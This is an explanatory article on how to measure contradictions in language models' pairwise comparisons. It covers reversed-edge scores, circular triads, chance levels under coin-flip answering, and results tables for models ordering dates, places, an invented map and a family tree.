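In the family tree, if a model answers that C is A's brother and that Z is C's son, then Z has to be A's nephew, and "cousin" would be a contradiction. The table has to record sex as well as generation. Lin and colleagues found that answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, made E both the great-grandfather of Z and the grandmother of X, which is a contradiction however the generations are arranged, because E would have to be both a man and a woman.

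To measure consistency alone, a researcher would have to search possible family trees for the one that disagrees with the fewest answers, and counting incoming arrows would not help. Lin and colleagues avoid this search by supplying ten facts meant to settle every relation and marking each answer right or wrong. Their kinship score is therefore an error rate, so a model that misread one fact but reasoned correctly from there would score poorly without ever contradicting itself.

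### Fitting positions instead of sorting

Lin and colleagues check their scores with a second method, which they call energy-based. It gives each object a position on a line, written x_i for object i, and adjusts the positions to suit the model's answers as well as possible. The positions always define an order, so the fitted result can't contain a cycle. An arrow from i to j means that i should come first, and it carries the penalty

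max(0, 1 + x_i − x_j).

The penalty is zero if j lies at least one unit after i. It is one if they share a position, and it grows the further i lies after j. The energy is the sum of the penalties over all arrows. If A, B, C and D from the earlier example are at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, the ten forward arrows have a penalty of zero, the arrow from C to A has a penalty of 3 and the arrow from D to C has a penalty of 2, so the energy is 5.

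The program first places the objects one at a time at random positions between 0 and 1. If an answer conflicts with a new object's position, the program moves that object to the other side of its neighbour, at half the distance. Gradient descent then repeatedly shifts every position a little in the direction that lowers the energy. Finally, Lin and colleagues read off the order of the fitted positions and count reversed edges as before.

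The energy is a sum of convex functions, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. However, the positions with the lowest energy may not give the fewest reversed edges. In a circular triad, placing A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2 reverses one edge and gives an energy of 3. The energy is also 3 when all three share one position, or when they stand close together in the order A, C, B, which reverses two edges. When answers are very inconsistent, many objects can end up bunched together in an order that means little.

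The two methods agreed closely on which models were more consistent. Lin and colleagues report an overall correlation of r = 0.982 between the scores, where 1 is a perfect linear match, and at least 0.93 for every set of scores they considered comparable. They take this as confirmation that both methods are valid.

That claim is too strong. Both methods count reversed edges in an order that may not be the best one, so their scores are upper bounds and can agree while both are too high. A correlation is also unaffected by any constant factor between the scores. For Llama-3-8B on the artworks, sorting gave 23.94% and the energy method gave 45.26%, even though the correlation for that dataset is high.

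The methods are also less independent than they look. While all the objects lie within one unit of each other, every penalty is active, and each step of gradient descent moves an object in proportion to the number of its incoming arrows minus the number of its outgoing ones. In the example, this difference is −4 for A, −2 for B, 2 for C and 4 for D, so the first steps push the objects towards the same order as sorting by incoming arrows.

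Agreement is weaker on the invented map. When the prompt gives each point's position relative to a central one, the published north-south scores for the nine models tested with both methods have a correlation of only about 0.86, mainly because DeepSeek-V3 scores 43.68% by sorting and 0% by the energy method. The two scores can't both come from the same full set of answers, because an energy score of zero means that some order fits every answer, and sorting would have found it. The model's east-west energy score is 0.90%. With at most 190 pairs, that can only be one reversed edge out of about 111, which corresponds to about 222 answers instead of 380, so the two methods probably scored different sets of replies.

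Some of the energy scores are above 100%. The highest is 112.11%, for DeepSeek-V2-16B, a smaller and older DeepSeek model, on the recent figures dataset. The fitted order did worse than its reverse, which would cut the reversed edges from 213 to 167 and the score to 88%. Sorting gave 64.36% for the same model and dataset. Baharev and colleagues mention a simple remedy that would have prevented any score above 100%, which is to count both the forward and the backward edges and keep the smaller number.

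Lin and colleagues also tested whether the energy method can recover a known order when some of the data is wrong. They took the true relations between the American states, reversed a random share of the arrows, fitted positions to the result and compared the fitted order with the true one. When few arrows were reversed, the method recovered the true order almost completely. The error grew roughly in proportion to the share of reversed arrows until that share reached about 30%.

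This works because each state is compared with fifty others. Random errors place a state too far east in some comparisons and too far west in others, so they largely cancel, and the states that change places are mostly neighbours. The test shows that the method can correct random errors, but a model's errors may follow a pattern. If a model always placed Maine west of every other state, that error would create no cycles, and the fitted order would put Maine furthest west.

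## Chance levels and other ways of counting cycles

A model that guesses would get an inconsistency score of about 82% on twenty objects. One might expect 50%, because a guess on a question with two possible answers is right about half the time. Other measures of contradiction have different chance levels, and some give a perfect score to a model that ignores the objects.

### What coin flips would score

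The 82% figure is a separate estimate, not a result from Lin and colleagues. It assumes that the model answers every question by flipping a fair coin, that the researcher asks about each pair in both orders, and that the score comes from sorting by incoming arrows. When both arrows between a pair point the same way, the estimate counts them as two arrows. Lin and colleagues must have done the same, at least with their energy method, to reach a score of 112.11%.

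For any two objects A and B, let X be the number of arrows from A to B minus the number from B to A. X is 2 or −2 with probability 1/4 each, and 0 with probability 1/2, so its variance is 2. Let D be B's count of incoming arrows minus A's. D includes X, and each of the other N − 2 objects adds 1 to its variance, so the variance of D is N. Sorting puts A first if D is positive and B first if D is negative.

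The number of reversed edges between the two objects is 1 − X/2 if A comes first and 1 + X/2 if B does. If the order had nothing to do with the answers, this would average one per pair, a score of 100%. But an arrow from A to B also raises B's count, which makes it more likely that B comes after A. If we treat X and D as normally distributed, X points the same way as the order by an average of (2/√N) × √(2/π). Half of that comes off the score, which leaves

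1 − √(2/(πN)).

This gives 82% for 20 objects and 89% for 51. The exact distribution of the counts gives the same rounded figures. With 20 objects, the score would typically vary by four or five percentage points between runs by chance.

If the researcher asks only one question per pair, the same reasoning gives a chance level of 1/2 − 1/√(πN), or about 37% for 20 objects and 42% for 51. A score of 37% is therefore no better than guessing in one design but far better in the other. Both figures apply only to sorting. An exact method would have a lower chance level because it would find an order that fits the coin flips better.

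A model that chooses at random among the four compass directions is flipping a fair coin on each axis, so the same chance levels apply to cities and states. They don't apply to the family tree, where the score is an error rate and a model choosing at random from 31 kinship terms would be wrong about 97% of the time.

A model that always answers "before" does worse than one that guesses at random. It scores 100%, because it contradicts itself on every pair. Random guesses contradict each other on only about half of the pairs, and sorting the objects can fit some of the remaining answers. A score well above 82% on twenty objects therefore suggests a habit, such as position bias, more than random answering.

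### Kendall and Smith's coefficient

Kendall and Smith's coefficient counts circular triads instead of reversed edges. A program doesn't have to check every triad, because the number of wins is enough. In a comparison of birth dates, an object "wins" when the model places it before another. If three objects fit an order, exactly one of them beats both of the others, while in a circular triad none does. An object with s wins comes first in s(s − 1)/2 triads that fit an order. Adding these up over all N objects and subtracting the total from the number of triads gives the number of circular ones:

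T = N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2.

In the earlier example, the model placed six cities correctly except that it put Boston west of San Francisco. San Francisco and Denver each have four wins, Chicago has three, Atlanta two, and New York and Boston one each. The sum is 6 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 16. There are 20 triads, so 20 − 16 = 4 are circular.

T is largest when the wins are spread as evenly as possible. Its maximum is N(N² − 1)/24 if N is odd and N(N² − 4)/24 if N is even. For twenty objects, ten would have ten wins and ten would have nine, which leaves 330 of the 1,140 triads circular. The coefficient, written ζ (zeta), is

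ζ = 1 − T/Tmax,

so it runs from 0 for the greatest possible number of circular triads to 1 for none.

Random guessing gives an average ζ above zero. Two of the eight possible outcomes for a triad are circular, so a quarter of all triads are circular on average. For twenty objects that is 285 triads out of a possible 330, and ζ is 1 − 285/330, or about 0.14. In general, the chance level is 3/(N + 2) for even N and 3/(N + 1) for odd N, which gives 0.06 for 51 objects but 0.38 for six. The model that misplaced Boston has a ζ of 0.5, since the maximum for six objects is eight circular triads. One wrong answer out of fifteen was enough to bring it close to the chance level, so ζ is not very informative for such a small set. With twenty objects, the same kind of mistake between the first and last objects in the order would create 18 circular triads and lower ζ only to 0.95.

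To tell whether a result could be luck, we also need to know how much the count varies. If a judge answers by coin flip, each triad contributes 3/16 to the variance. Two triads that share an arrow are still independent, because knowing one arrow doesn't change the chance that a triad is circular, so the variances add. For twenty objects, the standard deviation is about 14.6 triads, or 0.04 in ζ. A judge with a ζ above 0.25 is therefore very unlikely to be guessing, though that is a low standard for a model answering questions about dates.

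Chatterjee and Bhattacharya point out that coin flips describe most real comparisons poorly, because some objects are more likely to win than others. They show that when objects are drawn at random from a larger population, the triad count usually varies on the order of N^(5/2), compared with N^(3/2) for coin flips. The classical formula can therefore make ζ look much more precise than it is, and they give a way to calculate a confidence interval that doesn't assume guessing.

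One of their examples helps interpret values of ζ between chance and 1. Suppose a judge picks the right object with the same probability p for every pair, however far apart the two objects are. For large N, their formula gives ζ = (2p − 1)². A judge who is right 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one who is right 75% of the time scores 0.25. A judge with the same accuracy whose errors fall mainly between neighbouring objects scores much higher.

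### When the two orders disagree

The coefficient needs exactly one arrow per pair, so it can't represent two conflicting answers about the same pair. A researcher who asks each question in both orders has to decide how to handle such conflicts.

In *LLM-RankFusion*, Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2024) asked nine models which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. They compared 100 passages for each of 43 queries, showing each pair in both orders, and treated conflicting answers as a tie. Besides ordinary circular triads, they counted two other kinds as inconsistent. In one, A ties with B and B with C, but C beats A. In the other, A ties with B, but A beats C and C beats B.

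Counting all inconsistent triads instead of only circular ones almost reversed the ranking of the models. Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, averaged 0.72 circular triads per query, the fewest of the nine models, but had the highest total of inconsistent triads, 13,483. GPT-4 averaged 79 circular triads, the second most, but had the lowest total, 4,528. Gemma-7B almost always chose the passage in the same position, so most of its pairs became ties, and few arrows were left to form circular triads.

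The larger totals are hard to interpret too. Most of the inconsistent triads contain two ties, and these are contradictory only if a tie means that two passages are exactly equal. If a tie means that the model can't separate them, C can reasonably beat A even though neither differs clearly from B. The total can also fail to reflect position bias at all. A model that always chose the first passage would tie every pair and produce no inconsistent triads, whereas choosing by coin flip would make about 59% of triads (19 of every 32) inconsistent. These models are old, but a count that allows ties would have the same problem with new ones.

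### Testing small subsets, swapped names and negated questions

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, avoid the problem by testing the two kinds of contradiction separately. They measure transitivity as the share of subsets of K objects whose answers contain no cycle. They use K = 5 in their main results and sample up to 1,000 subsets when there are too many to check them all. Fixing K makes sets of different sizes easier to compare, because every subset is equally hard to answer consistently.

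The chance level depends on K. Liu and colleagues write that K objects allow 2^K combinations of answers, but for five objects that would be 32, fewer than the 120 possible orders. The correct number is two to the power of the number of pairs. Five objects have ten pairs and so 1,024 combinations, of which 120 contain no cycle, so random answers would score about 12%. With K = 3 they would score 75%, which makes it much harder to distinguish a good model from one that guesses. The error doesn't affect the published scores, but it makes this chance level harder to see.

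The relation graph behind this measure contains one answer per pair, and the questions always name the objects in the same order, so a model that always picks the object named first would score 100%. Two further scores can reveal this bias. The swapped-order score is the share of pairs for which the model makes the same choice when the names are swapped. The negation score is the share of questions for which the model reverses its answer when the relation is reversed, for example from "later" to "earlier". Coin flips would score 50% on both.

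Liu and colleagues ran the tests on three tasks. The task closest to questions about birth dates uses 70 short stories, each with at least seven events. The model sees the events out of order and answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether one event happens later than another. The table shows the results, as percentages, when the models answered immediately. The last column is the share of answers that matched human annotations.

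| Model | No cycle among five | Swapped order | Negation | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 88.4 | 56.0 | 49.7 | 61.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 95.3 | 70.8 | 54.5 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 88.2 | 79.9 | 63.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 95.9 | 73.9 | 76.9 | 70.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 93.5 | 77.8 | 80.8 | 70.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 97.2 | 85.5 | 73.3 | 60.2 |
| Phi-3-medium | 93.4 | 87.9 | 84.1 | 67.2 |
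| Gemma-2-9B | 96.0 | 86.5 | 66.9 | 72.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 86.2 | 66.7 | 81.7 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 93.8 | 91.9 | 91.1 | 73.5 |

In the first column, all ten models are far above 12%, though each had a lower share of subsets without a cycle when it reasoned in writing first. This column can be misleading by itself. About 88% of Llama-2-7B's subsets contain no cycle, but the model is close to chance on swapped order and negation. A model would produce this pattern if it judged about half of the pairs by the events and gave a default answer, such as "yes", to the rest.

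Phi-3-mini has the highest share of subsets without a cycle and the lowest agreement with humans. Llama-3-8B is second-lowest on cycles and second-highest on agreement. Ten models are too few to establish a general rule, but on this task a high transitivity score did not guarantee accuracy.

A training experiment gives further evidence that the tests measure different things. Liu and colleagues took human comparisons of summaries and flipped 10% of them at random. They then ranked the summaries by wins and losses and replaced the comparisons with ones that followed from the ranking. Training Llama-3-8B on these comparisons raised its share of subsets without a cycle from 81.1% to 95.4% and its swapped-order score from 70.2% to 91.2%, but its negation score fell slightly, from 63.8% to 60.8%. The negation score improved, to 87.9%, only when they added negated comparisons to the training data.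 Training on the unrepaired comparisons produced most of the gain on the other two tests, so the repair accounts for only part of that gain.

### Consistency within a run and stability between runs

A model's answers can be consistent within each run but differ between runs. Pokharel and colleagues argue that anyone who uses a model to rank people should measure both consistency within a run and stability between runs. They use ζ for the first and Kendall's τ (tau) for the second. Kendall's τ compares two rankings of the same objects. It is the number of pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

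A program can be consistent within each run without being stable across runs, and vice versa. For example, a program that shuffles the objects and then answers every question according to the shuffled order has a ζ of 1 in each run, but its rankings from different runs are unrelated. Another program could give pairwise answers full of cycles but return the same alphabetical list every time, which would make it perfectly stable.

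Pokharel and colleagues tested three small models: Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on output from DeepSeek-R1. Each prompt described either two households seeking homeless services in St. Louis and asked which was more vulnerable, or two patients from a Boston emergency department and asked which should be seen first. The data covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people in St. Louis, and 500 patients in Boston. The models' answers sometimes chose one case and then gave arguments for the other, so the researchers used a second language model to extract the final decision. Errors in this extraction may have caused some of the cycles.

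Comparing all 698 families would require 243,253 questions, so the researchers selected each pair with 40% probability. They estimated ζ from the triads for which they had all three answers. Each triad has a 6.4% chance of being complete, which still leaves about 360,000 complete triads for the single adults, the smallest of the homelessness groups. Then they repeated the process with a new selection of pairs, turned each set of answers into a ranking, and calculated τ between the two rankings.

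| Cases | Llama: ζ, τ | DeepSeek: ζ, τ | Qwen: ζ, τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 0.917, 0.923 | 0.851, 0.887 | 0.839, 0.925 |
| Families | 0.867, 0.880 | 0.815, 0.885 | 0.793, 0.930 |
| Emergency patients | 0.900, 0.895 | 0.839, 0.896 | 0.819, 0.897 |

Llama had the highest ζ and Qwen the highest τ in all three groups and among the single adults. Qwen also had the lowest ζ in every group except the single adults. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that choosing a model by only one of the measures could be misleading.

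The differences in ζ between Llama and the other models are large compared with those between two runs of the same model, which never exceed about 0.01 in the table. The differences in τ are less convincing. Among emergency patients, all three models are within 0.003 of each other, and among young people Qwen leads Llama by about 0.001. Since each τ comes from a single pair of runs, these gaps could easily be luck. The best evidence comes from the families, where Qwen leads by about 0.05 on stability but has the lowest consistency.

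The runs differ mainly in which pairs are chosen, so τ depends heavily on how many questions the researcher asks. In a simulation with thirty objects and a ζ of about 0.86, τ rose from roughly 0.55 with 20% of the pairs to 1.0 with all of them, while the estimate of ζ stayed the same. Liu and colleagues measured stability differently, by asking the same question ten times with some randomness in the replies, and found that models with fewer cycles also gave the same answer more often. The two findings are compatible because a model can give steady answers to each question while the ranking still changes with the selection of pairs.

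Pokharel and colleagues also infer that the language models' mistakes don't depend on the distance between objects in the way a standard model of noisy comparisons assumes. In that model, mistakes become rare as objects get further apart. If a longer list extends the range of the objects, the number of circular triads then grows only in proportion to the number of objects, N, while the number of possible triads grows with N³, so ζ approaches 1. In the language models' answers, the share of circular triads instead stayed about the same as N grew.

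The test doesn't support that inference. They varied N by taking random subsets of the same households or patients. A random triad from a random subset is also a random triad from the whole set, so the average share of circular triads has to stay the same whatever causes the mistakes. To test the claim, they would have to add objects beyond the existing range. The same fact does support their practical advice to ask about every pair in a small random sample before running a full ranking, because the share of circular triads in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in the whole set.

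### Low averages and individual graphs

When a study produces many relation graphs, an average can fail to show how many of them contain a contradiction. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four language models compare summaries of 30 news articles, with eight summaries per article. The models judged the summaries separately on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The results for coherence were as follows.

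| Judge | Average share of circular triads | Articles with at least one | Highest share for one article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 33.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 46.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 50.0% | 30.4% |

Although the averages were below 5%, between a third and a half of the articles had at least one circular triad. Across all four criteria, the share reached two thirds. Gupta and Kumar therefore recommend reporting the share of affected articles and the whole distribution along with the average.

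Part of the contrast is arithmetic. Eight summaries form 56 triads, so Llama's rate of 0.8% means about 0.45 circular triads per article. If these were scattered at random, about 36% of articles would have at least one, close to the observed 33.3%. Mistral's rate of 4.1% means about 2.3 circular triads per article. Random scattering would put at least one in about 90% of articles, but only 50% had any, so Mistral's contradictions were concentrated in certain articles. Some clustering is expected, because a single misplaced answer can create several circular triads at once.

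In Mistral's worst article, 17 of the 56 triads were circular. This is less than one standard deviation above the 14 expected from coin flips, so its choices on this article were indistinguishable from guessing. This result can't be seen from an average of 4.1%.

Gupta and Kumar also computed the exact minimum feedback arc set and used the resulting order to rank the eight systems that had written the summaries. Compared with counting wins, this brought the ranking closer to the human one for one judge, moved it further away for another, and made no difference for the other two. Each change involved only one pair of systems. The exact minimum measures contradiction more accurately, but here it was no better than counting wins for ranking the systems.

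### How close each answer was

All the counts so far treat narrow and firm preferences alike. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) object that if a judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C, a 49% probability that A beats C counts as a violation just as much as a 0% probability. Their alternative measure uses the probabilities the judge assigns to its two possible answers.

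The calculation converts each probability into log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. It then assumes that log-odds add up along a chain. If A beats B and B beats C, each with a probability of 73%, both probabilities correspond to log-odds of about 1, so A should beat C with log-odds of about 2, or a probability of 88%. The score measures how far each of the three probabilities is from the value the other two predict.

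This can show that a judge is close to a cycle, but it measures something broader than contradiction. If the judge gave A a 60% chance against C, the score would be above zero even though all three answers fit the order A, B, C. A judge that gave even odds on every pair would get a perfect score of zero without distinguishing between any of the objects.

Xu and colleagues applied both approaches to judgments of which of two answers followed an instruction better, asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the results. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the share of instructions with a violation was 4.0% when the three systems being compared differed clearly in quality and 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share was between 21% and 23% in every case, not far below the 25% that coin flips give when there are no ties, so this judge seems to have had trouble telling even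 clearly different answers apart.

### The measures side by side

In this table, N is the number of objects, and the chance levels assume fair, independent coin flips.

| Measure | What it counts | Range | Chance level | Effect of N | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency score, both orders (Lin and colleagues) | Reversed edges per unordered pair | 0–100% for the true minimum; the approximation can exceed 100% | 82% for 20 objects, 89% for 51 | Chance level rises towards 100% | Errors that fit an order |
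| Same score, one question per pair | Reversed edges per pair | 0–50% for the true minimum | 37% for 20, 42% for 51 | Chance level rises towards 50% | Position bias, if the objects are always named in list order |
| Kendall and Smith's ζ | Circular triads relative to the maximum | 0–1; higher is better | 0.14 for 20, 0.06 for 51 | Chance level falls towards 0 | Two-way contradictions |
| Share of circular triads (Gupta and Kumar) | Circular triads among all triads | 0 to 36% for 8 objects, 29% for 20 | 25% | Maximum falls towards 25% | Two-way contradictions; bad cases hidden in an average |
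| Inconsistent triads with ties (Zeng and colleagues) | Circular triads and two kinds with ties | 0 to nearly all triads | 59% of triads | Raw count grows with N³ | A model that always chooses the same position |
| Subsets without a cycle (Liu and colleagues) | Subsets of five that fit an order | 0–100%; higher is better | 12% | None; depends on subset size | Position bias; the number of cycles in a subset |
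| Swapped order (Liu and colleagues) | Pairs with the same choice both ways round | 0–100%; higher is better | 50% | None | Cycles of three or more |
| Negation (Liu and colleagues) | Answers that reverse when the relation does | 0–100%; higher is better | 50% | None | Cycles of three or more |
| Kendall's τ between runs (Pokharel and colleagues) | Agreement between two rankings | −1 to 1; higher is better | 0 | Rises with N if the share of pairs is fixed | Contradictions that recur in every run |
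| Soft deviation (Xu and colleagues) | Distance of probabilities from those predicted by the other pairs | 0 upwards; lower is better | Depends on the odds the judge gives | None; uses three objects at a time | A judge that gives even odds on everything |

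## Scores across models and datasets

Lin and colleagues tested twelve models released between April 2024 and April 2025. Five of them rarely gave contradictory answers about places but did so more often about dates. The other seven gave contradictory answers on every set of objects.

OpenAI made GPT-4o and two small reasoning models, o1-mini and o4-mini. Reasoning models are trained to work through a long chain of thought before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model, and the two "R1-Distill" models are small Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. Qwen2 and Qwen3 come from Alibaba. A figure such as 8B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

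### Real people, artworks and places

The table gives inconsistency scores as percentages. For places, the east-west score comes first and the north-south score second. The last row is the estimated score for coin flips.

| Model | Artworks | Ancient figures | Recent figures | Cities | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 13.7 | 1.1 | 0 / 0 | 0.9 / 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 0 / 1.1 | 0.4 / 0.9 |
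| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4 | 18.5 | 4.2 | 0 / 1.1 | 0.4 / 0.9 |
| o4-mini | 14.7 | 14.7 | 3.7 | 0.5 / 1.1 | 0.7 / 1.8 |
| o1-mini | 21.9 | 36.8 | 14.5 | 4.7 / 3.7 | 2.3 / 2.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 82.2 / 25.5 | 88.2 / 24.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.2 | 56.1 | 50.1 | 83.9 / 17.9 | 73.8 / 20.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.8 | 55.8 | 32.1 | 37.7 / 23.2 | 35.4 / 28.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.7 | 61.1 | 49.6 | 62.6 / 43.5 | 58.4 / 35.7 |
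| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 56.4 | 83.7 | 64.4 | 82.4 / 59.4 | 89.7 / 68.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.0 | 67.4 | 64.2 | 62.6 / 63.7 | 68.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2 | 57.1 | 63.0 | 74.8 / 75.1 | 79.5 / 79.0 |
| *Coin flips* | *82* | *82* | *82* | *82 / 82* | *89 / 89* |

For the best models, these percentages come from only a few answers. GPT-4o's 4.2% on the artworks is 8 reversed edges out of 380, and DeepSeek-R1's 3.7% is 7. Ties between artworks from the same year could account for all of them. On the cities, GPT-4o has no reversed edges. On the east-west axis, o4-mini has one, which must come from a two-way contradiction because matching answers add reversed edges two at a time.

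At the other extreme, DeepSeek-V2-16B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B all score between 82% and 84% on the east-west order of the cities, which is what coin flips would produce. For the states, coin flips would give 89%, typically varying by about two points. DeepSeek-V2-16B and Llama-3-8B are at that level, but Qwen2-7B does better than guessing, at 74%. A score at the chance level doesn't prove that a model guessed, because a model that answered soundly on a fifth of the pairs and gave the same fixed answer on all the others would score about 80%.

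Llama-3-8B scores 82% on the east-west axis for cities but only 26% on the north-south axis. All five small models outside the Qwen3 family score higher on the east-west axis for both cities and states, and Lin and colleagues attribute this gap to mistakes in comparing negative longitudes. Unreadable replies can't explain the gap, because each reply, such as "northeast", supplies an arrow for both axes. The five more consistent models' scores on the two axes differ by about one point at most.

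Ten of the twelve models contradicted themselves more about the ancient figures than about the recent ones. GPT-4o had 2 reversed edges for the recent figures and 26 for the ancient ones, and o1-mini went from 14% to 37%. The exceptions are Llama-3-8B, whose two scores differ by about a point or less, and Qwen3-235B, whose results are doubtful for other reasons. The two sets differ in fame as well as period, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

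Lin and colleagues find no clear relationship between size and consistency among the open models. Llama-3-8B, for example, did better than both DeepSeek-V2-16B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on all three sets of dates. But these models come from different developers and differ in far more than size. DeepSeek-V2-16B, for instance, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. Lehmann and colleagues tested three sizes each of Qwen3 and the open model OLMo2. The larger models compared rivers, cities and other objects more accurately, while the smallest did barely better than chance. Chain of thought narrowed the difference. Size probably does matter, but the models in Lin and colleagues' study differ in too many other ways to show its effect.

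Reasoning training didn't guarantee consistency when a model had to recall dates. DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest reversed edges on the artworks and the ancient figures, and tied with GPT-4o on the recent figures, with two each. But GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had fewer reversed edges than o1-mini and o4-mini on all three sets of dates, although the difference from o4-mini on the ancient figures was small (26 to 28). OpenAI markets o1-mini and o4-mini as small models, so they may know fewer dates, and reasoning can't supply missing facts. Reasoning does seem to help a model that has the facts. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a fairer comparison because they share a base model, and R1 had about half as many reversed edges as V3 on the artworks and the ancient figures, and a quarter as many on the recent ones.

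Lin and colleagues also used the fitted orders to draw a map of the states for each model. GPT-4o's map resembled the real one, with some states slightly out of place, while Qwen2-7B's was close to random. Of these two models, the more consistent one was also more accurate.

### The invented map and the family tree

The prompt supplies the facts for the invented map and the family tree, so the scores no longer depend on recall. The map columns again list the east-west score first.

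| Model | Map: coordinates | Map: from one centre | Map: chain of steps | Family tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 / 0 | 4.7 / 3.7 | 72.7 / 72.2 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 26.7 / 26.2 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.1 / 58.9 | 31.1 / 43.7 | 81.3 / 73.9 | 10.8 |
| o4-mini | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3.2 | 2.0 |
| o1-mini | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0 | 6.3 / 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.5 / 30.1 | 61.7 / 44.0 | 76.2 / 76.9 | 68.6 |
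| Qwen2-7B | 64.9 / 61.7 | 58.4 / 60.8 | 73.6 / 83.7 | 71.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.6 / 22.1 | 17.4 / 10.6 | 79.8 / 72.8 | 33.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 27.4 / 30.8 | 23.2 / 14.8 | 55.1 / 57.3 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 80.2 / 80.8 | 75.8 / 67.4 | 83.0 / 75.1 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 67.9 / 61.6 | 59.5 / 68.9 | 74.2 / 70.5 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6 / 72.7 | 61.1 / 59.5 | 70.4 / 80.7 | 8.8 |
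| *Random answers* | *82 / 82* | *82 / 82* | *82 / 82* | *97* |

The map scores seem to count contradictions rather than errors, although Lin and colleagues leave this unclear. Twenty-six of the nonzero scores are whole multiples of 1/380, as expected from a complete set of 380 answers, and all 26 are even multiples. Dividing the number of reversed edges by 190 pairs would produce only even multiples, whereas error rates should have produced some odd ones, especially for models that often contradict themselves.

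The form of the context had a large effect. GPT-4o made no contradictions when given coordinates, but scored 4% to 5% when given distances from one central point. The two prompts contain equivalent information, since a point's distances east and north of the centre are its coordinates with the centre at zero. They differ only in wording, with the second prompt using phrases such as "east (5 units)" instead of signed numbers. Some smaller models did better with distances. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score fell from 30% with coordinates to 17% with distances on the east-west axis, and from 22% to 11% on the north-south axis.

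When the prompt gave only the step from each point to the next, GPT-4o's scores rose to about 73% and 72%, not far below what coin flips would score. Two points chosen at random are seven steps apart on average, so a typical question required adding up seven signed numbers on each axis. Reasoning models did much better than the others, which all scored above 70%. o4-mini's scores were 0% and 3%, o1-mini's were both 6%, and DeepSeek-R1's were both about 26%. DeepSeek-R1's percentages are consistent with about 367 answers instead of 380, so it may have failed to finish some of the longest calculations.

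The family-tree scores are error rates over 102 answers per model. They range from 2.0% (two wrong) for o4-mini to 84.3% (86 wrong) for DeepSeek-V2-16B. The longest chain of inference has five steps. According to Lin and colleagues, most mistakes involved in-laws or a person's sex. The models o1-mini, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 each got nine to eleven answers wrong, which is too close to rank them, particularly since the puzzle leaves some relationships open.

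### Scores that seem wrong

Qwen3-235B is one of the larger models in the study, yet it scores 63% and 73% when the prompt gives every coordinate, even though it only has to compare two pairs of small whole numbers to answer correctly. On the family tree, the same model ties for second place, with nine mistakes in 102 answers and 31 terms to choose from. The smaller Qwen3-30B shows the same odd pattern: it scores at least 59% on every set of dates and places, but only 14% on the family tree. Lin and colleagues group Qwen3-235B with the small models and don't comment on the discrepancy.

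Qwen3-30B's scores don't vary with difficulty as GPT-4o's do. It scores 68% and 62% with coordinates and 74% and 71% with a chain of steps, although the chain is far harder. It also does about as badly on recent celebrities as on medieval poets. A lack of ability should make scores vary with difficulty, so a fault that affects the answers regardless of the question would explain these results better.

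The program may have picked up the wrong words from long replies or matched replies to the wrong pairs. Missing replies can't be the cause, because Qwen3-235B's scores on the dates are all consistent with 378 answers out of 380. A general failure to find the boxed answers is unlikely, because the program could evidently read them for the family tree. The Qwen3 models don't appear in the second set of scores or in a side experiment on contradictory premises, which suggests that the researchers added them late, possibly with different settings.

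Other research on the same model family also makes a real failure implausible. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave eleven open models, including some Qwen3 models, two relations among three people or things and asked for the third. The relations included family ties and orderings such as age. Models above about ten billion parameters inferred the answer reliably in most settings, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names, and comparing two coordinates in the prompt is hardly more difficult.

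DeepSeek-V3 has a related anomaly. When the prompt includes coordinates, it scores 51% and 59% with sorting but 10% and 12% with the energy-based method. The lower scores are consistent with 12 and 14 reversed edges out of 119 pairs, which would mean about 238 answers instead of 380. For the chain of steps, the energy-based scores are consistent with only 73 pairs.

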